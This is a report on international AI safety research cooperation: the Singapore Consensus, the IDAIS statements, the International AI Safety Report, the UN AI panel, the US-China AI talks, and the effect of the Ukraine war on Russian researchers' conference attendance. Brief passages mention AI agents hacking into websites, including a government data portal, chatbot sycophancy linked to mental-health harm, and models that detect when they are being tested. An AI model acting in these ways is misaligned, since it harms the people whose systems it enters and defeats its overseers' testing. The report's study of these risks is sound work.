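The 2025 edition divided AI safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of a harm. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when something goes wrong.

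Participants met again on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, up from 11 countries the year before. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. People from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed, as did an official from India's technology ministry. The involvement of so many officials makes the process closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2, even though everyone contributed in a personal capacity.

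The biggest change to the framework in 2026 was the addition of a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for AI failures and misuse. The contributors separated it from "control", where it had been in 2025, because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough.

The contributors also saw an especially urgent need for research on misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and on open-weight models. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which the contributors estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. They also wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems.

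A companion report covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. It lists ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the contributors compared rules and guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. They found that some practices were well established, but considered the safety of many agents working together an open research problem.

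The contributors insist that the consensus is about science and is "not a policy document". This makes it easier for a Huawei engineer and an OpenAI researcher to put their names to the same text, but their doing so doesn't show whether they would accept the same restrictions.

### Other dialogues between China and the United States

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is older than IDAIS, and others have started since. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants came from China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe, and North and South America, and worked in industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House Rule, and Concordia AI's account describes the participants but not their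 conclusions.

Some people run several of these channels. Scott Singer of Carnegie, who worked on the report by Bengio and colleagues, also convenes Track 2 dialogues. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Beijing for a seminar with Andrew Yao and others at Tsinghua. Small visits like this may matter more than the big meetings, because people can raise a difficult point without having to agree on a public text.

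### Who signs, and what a signature means

The first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people. Six people signed all four: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Heide and Gleave. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Participants who already know each other can continue earlier discussions and may trust each other more, but a fourth signature from the same person adds little evidence that a view is spreading.

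IDAIS has brought together the two leading AI powers but not many other countries. People at Chinese institutions account for 43 of the signatures, people in the United States and Canada for 41 and people in Europe for 14. Nobody on the lists gave an institution in Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, Africa or Latin America. Chinese participation is much higher than at the 2017 Asilomar conference, where only one participant was counted under China.

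The Singapore process involves a wider group than IDAIS. Eight of the 14 members of its 2026 steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, compared with only nine of the roughly 100 other contributors. Several of the people in charge also write together. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, with other colleagues, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting.

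A statement's list of signatories is not a reliable record of who attended the meeting. Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI thinks his visit to Shanghai in July 2025 was his first to China. If so, he joined the Beijing meeting remotely or signed afterwards. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting his laboratory co-hosted but is not on the list. The lists also include employees of the organisers, such as four from the Safe AI Forum on the Venice list.

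It matters more that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, has not signed any of the four statements. He attributes recent AI security incidents mainly to bad engineering, not to a threat to humanity, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatory lists do not show whether the organisers invited him. "Consensus" here means agreement among people who came to a meeting about extreme risks, most of whom presumably already took those risks seriously.

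The organisers and their partners are open about this selection. The Safe AI Forum wants to build shared understanding among "key global actors", and the London signatories wrote that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. On this view, a meeting of two blocs suits the problem. Writing in Noema, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, compared IDAIS with the first Pugwash conference, which about thirty scientists attended in 1957. He argued that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral authority to counter the money and security fears that drive AI development.

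But not all the signatories are disinterested. They include Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of its competitor Stepfun; and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Their presence weakens Gardels's argument but arguably makes the meetings more useful, since developers would have to carry out most of the proposals. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is on the lists.

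The signatures still have some value, perhaps most on the Chinese side. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps set AI standards, signed in Shanghai, publicly endorsing the claim that current AI systems can undermine human control. A government that wanted to dismiss loss of control as a Western worry would have had reason to discourage them from signing.

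### Have the statements changed any policy?

Ya-Qin Zhang credited the statements with informing policy in China and elsewhere, but he named no law or regulation. An official text that cites a statement, or an official who recalls acting on one, would support his claim, but the public evidence is weaker than that.

The Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) does show that scientists can get access to senior officials. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that on 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was under way, Hinton and other experts met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of China's Politburo. Chen talked of steering AI in a safe and beneficial direction, but the official accounts do not record which risks the guests raised. Hinton was also in town to speak at the World Artificial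 Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which opened on 26 July, so Chen might have met him without IDAIS.

Some of the ideas have spread. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement when it proposed red lines for AI behaviour. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against the framework. Its subjects resemble those on the Beijing list, and its warning levels resemble the Venice proposals, which two of the laboratory's scientists had signed.

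This is the most concrete sign of influence, though on a laboratory rather than a government. Influence may also have run the other way, or come from elsewhere. Zhou Bowen proposed yellow and red lines at WAIC in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the Venice one. Western developers also already had voluntary policies with similar thresholds, and the Venice signatories said they were building on those policies.

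China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes may also have been a result of the Venice meeting. The Venice signatories urged governments to support such institutes, and five months later a group of Chinese institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in France. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for how China governs advanced AI. A Chinese official later confirmed that it had government support. But Britain, the United States and others had set up institutes before the Venice meeting, so China already had examples to follow.

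Similar wording is even weaker evidence. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned of threats to critical infrastructure three months after the London signatories did, and insisted that AI remain under human control. But China's premier, Li Qiang, had already said much the same about human control at the 2025 conference.

Governments have not created the international body that IDAIS participants have wanted since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* reports that a month later, scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks.

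## Who takes part in the scientific processes that governments run?

Governments decide who takes part in these processes, by inviting countries to a summit or nominating experts to a panel. China and Ukraine have taken part in most of them. Russia has had a place only at the United Nations. The United States was involved from the start, but by February 2026 it no longer had an adviser on one panel and had voted against another. The processes deal with AI safety and the wider effects of AI, so their membership doesn't show how much countries cooperate in science as a whole.

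| Process | China | United States | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | On the guest list | On the guest list | Not on the list | On the guest list |
| Safety Report advisers, July 2025 | Nominee | Nominee | No nominee | Nominee |
| Safety Report advisers, February 2026 | Nominee | No nominee | No nominee | Nominee |
| UN panel, appointed February 2026 | Supported it through the Group of 77 | Voted against | Nominee appointed | Abstained |
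| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | Took part | Took part at working level | Took part | Took part |

### The guest list for Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. The table includes only Bletchley because its guest list still largely determines which countries nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

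The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides Britain's, including those of China, Ukraine and the United States but not Russia's. It also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. It lists no Russian university or company.

The list gives no reason for Russia's absence, but Britain apparently never invited Russia to the summit. A later notice about the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* describes the 30 countries on the advisory panel as those Britain had invited, and Russia is not one of them. The notice gives no reason for this either.

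### The argument over inviting China

China's invitation, by contrast, caused a public argument. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider it and to work with allies instead of with countries that seek to undermine freedom and democracy. Sunak answered in a speech that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Being a leading AI power cannot have been the only criterion for an invitation, since Britain also invited countries such as Rwanda.

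Truss's position had some support in the government's own policy. As Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) points out, Britain had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for a worldwide wave of cyberattacks. But the same policy left room for constructive relations, depending on how China behaved. Chatham House also saw practical reasons to invite China, which was a leading developer of AI and had already written detailed regulations for it. Several G7 leaders were expected to miss the summit, and China's presence would make up for some of the lost prestige.

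China also had reason to hesitate. On 17 October the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and two days before the summit it was still unclear whether a Chinese delegation would come. But Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, did attend, and shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising the risks of AI and promising to cooperate on them. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which one American analyst took as a reference to the chip restrictions.

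Experts interviewed in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) disagreed about how much China's attendance mattered. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought the invitation was very important because China and the United States were the two major developers of the most advanced models. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected little cooperation. Drexel said that American diplomats had often tried to separate shared problems such as climate change and space debris from the wider rivalry, and felt that China kept using them as bargaining chips. Taking part in safety talks might also give China time to catch up.

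Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that countries can cooperate on a common interest even if they don't get on in general. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1968, when they agreed on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is somewhat generous, because that treaty mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons, while rules for advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China.

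Chatham House had expected Britain to want China in a new international body for AI research as well. China did get an adviser on the scientific report that came out of the summit.

### How the Safety Report's advisers are nominated

The governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

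The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Each country nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the text, but Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers and a separate group of senior advisers.

Many of the panel's members are not researchers, despite its name. The July 2025 notice lists 31 people and two vacant places. More than half worked for governments or international organisations, and only six or seven for universities or research institutes. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ukraine nominated Oleksii Molchanovskyi, who chairs its expert committee on AI development. The United States nominated Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Mexico and Japan each nominated a company executive.

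According to the notice, the members' second job is to promote the report's findings in their own countries, and an official may be more useful for that than a professor.

### What the advisers may change

Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice during the writing of each report and comments on drafts. If members disagree about the content, Bengio and the secretariat try to build a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. As chair, he also makes the final decisions on the report's scope, the choice of writers and the exact wording. The members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

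So a government cannot block a sentence it dislikes. Its nominee can only persuade the chair or record a dissent. The rules were written for the first report and were due for review afterwards, but the advisers have no more power over the second. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and give the writing team full discretion over the content.

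This protects the findings from political bargaining and lets a country nominate an adviser without agreeing to anything. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a country's presence on the panel does not mean that it accepts the report's conclusions.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies. The 18 companies that Bengio and colleagues thank include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and two from South Korea, but none from China. Four Chinese companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus later that year, so some Chinese developers are willing to comment on safety documents. Chinese views reached the Safety Report mainly through China's nominee, the senior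 advisers Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was in the writing group.

Britain has more influence over the process than the other countries because it pays for part of the administration. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

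### The 2025 and 2026 panels

For the January 2025 report, 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated advisers, according to Lewis Silkin's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a summary on the law firm's website. The July 2025 notice also lists 33, made up of 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed 32. The only difference between these two lists is that the later one omits the United States.

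Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 report, although it had backed the first. The American nominee was still on the list in July 2025, as planning for the second report was ending, so the change probably came later. The report's forewords and list of contributors contain no explanation for the change.

American scientists continued to take part. At least eight of the 24 senior advisers worked at American universities or research institutes, and the writing group included researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. The advisers could only comment, so losing one probably made little difference to the text. The loss may matter more for what happens to the report afterwards, because the panel no longer has a member whose job is to promote the findings in Washington.

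Russia has no nominee, and none of the writers or senior advisers lists an affiliation there. None lists one in Ukraine either, although Ukraine has a nominee.

The report's scope also narrowed between the two editions. The first included bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment, while the second concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel.

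### The vote on the UN panel

The UN panel can draw on a much wider membership. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. Tanner and colleagues write that the selection covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five UN regional groups.

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly considered the list on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Without that request, the Assembly might well have approved the list by consent, as it did the same day when it appointed two people, one of them American, to another UN body.

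The US representative cited national sovereignty and also accused the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which discusses the panel's findings, of overreach. In the American view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what governments might later do with its reports.

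The Assembly appointed all 40 people to three-year terms, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

Ukraine's position was quite different from the American one. It had joined a statement by the European Union and other countries welcoming the panel, and it objected only to the Russian nominee. Its representative said the expert might have a conflict of interest because of links to Russian institutions, including, by Ukraine's account, a role managing the state-owned bank. The UN's summary of the speech does not mention the war. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject the Russian expert without rejecting the other 39 members. Abstaining was a way to record its complaint.

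A job at a state-owned company does not by itself prove that someone takes instructions, and several of the Safety Report's advisers are serving officials. But conflicts of interest matter more on the UN panel, because its members are jointly responsible for their text, while the Safety Report's advisers only comment on a text that others write.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. China's own representative wanted the panel to prioritize capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, and Iran's made a similar request. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Britain had done this for the Safety Report before the first edition came out.

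### The UN panel's first report

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chair the panel, presented its preliminary report in Geneva at the first session of the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe the session as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a senior politician.

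The report's seven areas extend well beyond AI safety to include the economy, human rights, child safety and the environment, several of which the Safety Report had just dropped. On safety, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also documented links between severe harm to mental health and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. The panel warned governments that clear evidence of a risk may come too late for them to act on it.

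The report's breadth reflects a disagreement about priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that answers to all governments can hardly limit itself to the dangers of the most advanced models, because only a few countries produce them. The Safety Report can focus on those dangers, which is one argument for having both reports.

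Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues questioned the panel's independence almost at once. Their critique, *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*, appeared in Tech Policy Press on 8 July and is on Tanner and colleagues' reading list. The European Union and Britain had both said in February that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence.

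There is some reason for concern, because the Assembly's members decide who sits on the panel, and a few governments and a private fund help pay for it. The co-chairs refuse to make policy recommendations, which gives governments less to fight over, but readers who suspect bias will still want to know who decides which evidence is included. Clear rules on interests and dissent would probably help more, such as the Safety Report's requirement of openness about contributors' interests.

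The panel has three years to build a reputation, but the Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's next annual report is due to inform that session. Shorter papers on child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of different forms of AI governance should come out before then.

### Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

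China takes part in the UN's work and is also building an institution of its own. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. That autumn, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, part of which the United States skipped. The organization's headquarters would provisionally be in Shanghai.

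The next Shanghai conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2026, less than two weeks after the UN session in Geneva. Five ministries and government agencies organised it with the city, and it included a high-level meeting on AI governance. Officials had announced more than 1,400 guests, more than 140 forums and more than 300 new products. The event also included an academic conference for research papers, but science was only one part of it. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the new organisation.

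Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to work together on innovation, which is quite different from a scientific assessment. A country's signature on the founding agreement does not show whether its researchers will take part. The organisation could still affect scientific contact if it becomes the main place where its members discuss AI, because scientists from non-member countries might then have less say in those discussions.

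At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a growth-oriented approach to AI. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, expanded to 24 signatories at the same meeting. Both groups compete with the UN for governments' attention, though neither is a scientific body. China has also continued to use UN meetings. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to share their methods and resources for testing AI models.

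### The official US-China AI Dialogue

The two governments also talk directly, but after official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, they held no more for over two years. Xiao (2026) found this gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

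The first new round took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of talks on economic relations and trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated the AI talks as part of that trade process. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the AI talks, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both are economic officials, not scientists. The link to trade gives the AI talks regular meetings and access to powerful people, but it may also make them easier to suspend if a dispute over tariffs or chips escalates.

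During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries formally agreed to establish the dialogue, in which they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes a possible use for the channel. OpenAI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems in the same way, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A channel could help with that. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that its usefulness depends heavily on who answers at each end and on what counts as an incident, which might be a stolen model,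 an intrusion or even a market crash.

Such questions are partly technical, and so is the agenda that Bessent set out for November, which included exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release. Scientists who do this testing could contribute as members of the delegations or through the unofficial dialogues.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*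 (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without limiting this to military uses. Because only the US side has described the military agreement in detail, it is hard to hold either government to it.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue. The two governments had set the next round for 27 November, and UDN reported that their teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle its agenda and participants. No outcome appears to have become public by early December.

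## How have the invasion of Ukraine and other wars changed who attends conferences?

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, far fewer researchers from Russian institutions appeared at international conferences. The number of conference papers they published fell by more than 40% in a year, although travel probably fell by less. Ukrainian researchers face different obstacles, including wartime limits on men leaving the country. The evidence on both countries covers science as a whole, not AI research in particular.

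### What organisers did in 2022

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, was due to open in St Petersburg in July 2022. The previous one, in Rio de Janeiro, drew 10,506 people, according to Scientific American (2022). Within three days of the invasion, the International Mathematical Union (IMU) decided to move the congress. Lancaster writes in *Associations cancel meetings in Russia as scientists urge boycott* that national mathematical societies and more than 100 of the speakers had put pressure on the IMU.

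The International Mathematical Union (IMU) announced in *国际数学联盟关于2022国际数学家大会的最新声明* (2022) that the International Congress of Mathematicians would take no money from the Russian government and give its officials no role, but would welcome all mathematicians, including Russians. The congress took place online and was free. According to IMU's *ICM 2022*, the union held its general assembly and award ceremony in Helsinki. One prize went to Nikolai Andreev of the Steklov Institute, which belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences.

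Conferences inside Russia suffered more. *How Russian mathematics lost to the war*, published by T-invariant, a website run by émigré Russian academics, reports that most of the mathematical meetings planned around the congress did not take place. The Euler Institute in St Petersburg cancelled almost all its conferences. An administrative ban on travel to Russia stopped Swedish mathematicians who wanted to attend one in the summer of 2022. Lancaster reports that anthropologists and toxinologists, who study natural poisons, also cancelled congresses in the city.

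CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, cut ties with Russia in stages. On 8 March it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, according to Physics World's *Ukraine crisis* (2022). Later that month it said it would suspend or cancel all joint events with institutions in Russia and Belarus. Hundreds of scientists from Russian institutions worked at CERN, and the physicist John Ellis was relieved that the laboratory had not ended all collaboration with them. CERN later went further, and a 2025 report in Science was headlined "Banished from world's biggest physics lab".

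The European Commission stopped paying Russian organisations under existing research contracts and said it would sign no new ones. Most European governments ended official projects with Russian institutions but did not forbid personal contact.

Scientific associations disagreed about how to treat individual members. IATUL, an association of university libraries, suspended its Russian members for 2022–2023 and excluded them from its conference (*Temporary suspension of active cooperation with Russian members*). By contrast, the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) says that in July 2022 it allowed scientists who did not actively support the war to attend conferences under the union's name instead of their employer's. Russian physicists can therefore attend without being counted under a Russian affiliation.

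### How many conference papers disappeared

Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) counted conference papers with at least one author based in Russia. It found about 35,000 in 2021, 20,000 in 2022 and 10,597 in 2023. The 2023 count is incomplete, because the article came out on 14 November and databases often add papers months after a conference, so it can't be compared directly with the full-year count for 2022.

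*Трансформация публикационной стратегии российских исследователей* (Kuznetsova, 2024), a set of slides, gives later figures for conference papers as a percentage of all papers, for Russia and for the world. The slides are based on Scopus, a large database of publications.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with a Russia-based author | – | – | about 35,000 | about 20,000 | 10,597 by mid-November |
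| Conference papers as a share of Russian output | 28.8% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Conference papers as a share of world output | 18.2% | 15.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The Russian share fell steeply in 2022 and then only slightly in 2023. ZN.UA's *Free Fall Of Russian Science*, by a Ukrainian campaigner for sanctions, gives figures for the most viewed papers that imply about 117,000 Russian publications in 2022 and 114,000 in 2023. Applying the percentages to these totals, Russian authors probably published between 17,000 and 20,000 conference papers in 2023. This rough estimate suggests that most of the fall came in the first year. In 2025 Science|Business still described Russian representation at conferences as dwindling.

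The figure for 2021 was also unusually high. In *Российский Конференционный Взрыв*, Sterligov (2021) compared 50 countries before the war and found that conference papers had grown abnormally fast in Russia, mostly at universities. He suspected that this was because the government rewarded researchers for publications in international databases. He also described a market for local conferences whose organisers got their proceedings into those databases through major international publishers. In *Anatomy of the Abnormal Growth in the Number of Russian Publications*, Kosyakov (2023) confirmed the rapid growth but doubted that these local conferences were as poor as people assumed.

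Papers from conferences inside Russia, whatever their quality, are not evidence of foreign travel. This matters a great deal for the *Journal of Physics: Conference Series*, where Russian authors had published more papers since 2000 than in any other series. Their output there fell from nearly 6,000 papers in 2021 to 1,023 in 2022, which accounts for about a third of the total fall. The series' British publisher had stopped commissioning material from Russian institutions and conferences in March 2022 (Harper, 2022, *Situation in Ukraine*). A physicist could therefore have spoken at the same Russian meeting in both years but published in the series only in 2021.

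Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born research director at a French university, told Science|Business that he would once have expected a dozen or two Russians at a conference but now saw one or two, or none. His account covers only the conferences he attends, but a fall in papers from conferences held in Russia would not explain what he saw.

### Why Russian researchers stopped coming

Several possible causes began within weeks of each other, which makes them hard to separate.

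The Russian science ministry stopped counting conference participation when it assessed researchers, which removed one reason for them to attend. On 21 March 2022 the science minister, Valery Falkov, announced a moratorium on judging research teams by their papers in international databases, according to Interfax's *Russian authorities declare moratorium on publication of materials in int'l scientific publications*. ISSEK (2023), a statistics institute at HSE University in Moscow, reports that the government later extended the moratorium through 2024.

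Reports differ on whether the ministry also banned attendance. Interfax wrote that it had "suspended" participation in international conferences. A Reuters report carried by Euronews, *Russia tells its academics to avoid international conferences this year* (2022), said the ministry had advised against attending conferences abroad. Times Higher Education's *Russia bars academics from international conferences* (2022) called it a ban, and quoted a Russian researcher who said Russians were "used to avoiding such useless regulations". If assessments had driven the earlier boom in papers, losing that reward probably mattered more than any ban, at least for conferences in Russia.

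Travel to Western conferences became harder for researchers in Russia. Direct flights to the European Union and the United States ended, and tickets with a change in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates cost two or three times as much. Russian bank cards stopped working in Europe. Researchers told The Moscow Times (2024) that visas and international payments were also among their most common problems.

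American visa figures support the complaint about visas, though they cover all Russian applicants, not only scientists. The United States refused between 15% and 17% of Russian applications before the invasion, 26% in 2022 and almost 40% in 2023, according to DW's *Reports* (2024). The State Department could not say whether scientists did worse than other applicants. Some physicists blamed overworked officials rather than a policy against Russians. After one doctoral student had waited six months for a visa, colleagues asked an American Nobel laureate to help, and the student learned the next day that the visa was ready.

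Kalinichev blames fear of prosecution. Russia has arrested several scientists on suspicion of treason, including three who worked on hypersonic missiles. One of them, 76-year-old Anatoly Maslov, went on trial in June 2023. His colleagues protested that he had only spoken at international conferences and taken part in international projects. Kalinichev says that some of the accused had obtained clearance from the security services at the time.

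An anonymous scientist in Russia told Science|Business that fear of a treason charge was "not an important factor", and that travel costs and visas were the main reasons for the fall in attendance. The scientist said many Russians still worked and published with Europeans. This account may differ from Kalinichev's because the two know different people. Kalinichev lives abroad and helps to run T-invariant, which reports on repression, while a scientist in Russia who still has European collaborators is more likely to know others who do.

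The danger also depends partly on the field. El Español's *Rusia cambia de aliados* (2026) reports that some humanities scholars travelled to Europe without much trouble in 2025, while controls were tighter in fields related to security. Cancer research has little to do with military secrets, yet Andrei Gudkov, a Moscow-born cancer researcher in New York State, told Science|Business that some Russian colleagues were afraid to take his calls.

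Emigration also reduces the Russian count, because a researcher who moves from Moscow to Berlin drops out of the Russian figures even if they keep going to the same conferences. Estimates of how many have left vary widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper in exile, had counted more than 270 academics who had left by August 2023, with computer science the most affected field. Kalinichev thought the true number could be up to ten times higher, and the science journalist Alexandra Borissova Saleh put it in the thousands at least.

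Lovakov, in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, tracked the country that researchers named most often on their papers and found that Russia had a substantial net loss of researchers from 2022 to 2024, about 0.8% of active researchers a year. Official Russian statistics show the reverse, a net gain of 188 people with research degrees in 2022 and 324 in 2023, according to ISSEK. The official figures include people with degrees who no longer do research and may miss those who leave without telling the authorities. Lovakov's method is therefore better suited to measuring researchers' migration, although it misses emigrants who keep a Russian affiliation.

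Russia has since tightened its controls. In July 2025 the ministry reportedly advised scientists to brief it in detail about upcoming meetings with foreign colleagues. Alexander Fradkov, a senior member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, called the orders "ridiculous and impossible" in an open letter quoted by The Moscow Times (2025). In January 2026 the ministry told institutions to check events in "unfriendly" countries for signs of politicisation. Holod (2026), a Russian news site, reports that there are 49 such countries, including every G7 member.

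This advice came a month after Polish police arrested the Russian archaeologist Alexander Butyagin on a Ukrainian warrant over his excavations in Crimea (The Moscow Times, 2026). The letter only advised institutions to decide in advance whether each trip was appropriate, although El Español's headline calls the new policy a prohibition. Two leading Moscow universities had already begun sending researchers to Turkey and Saudi Arabia instead of their usual destinations.

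A Russian government decree of November 2025 requires institutions to coordinate with the Federal Security Service (FSB) on civilian research involving foreigners, according to *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2025). Holod reports that approval has been compulsory since March 2026 and can take 70 days, including up to 60 for the FSB. With a wait that long, a researcher who has an idea a month before a conference deadline could not start work with a foreign partner in time.

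### Departures and co-authors in Ding's study

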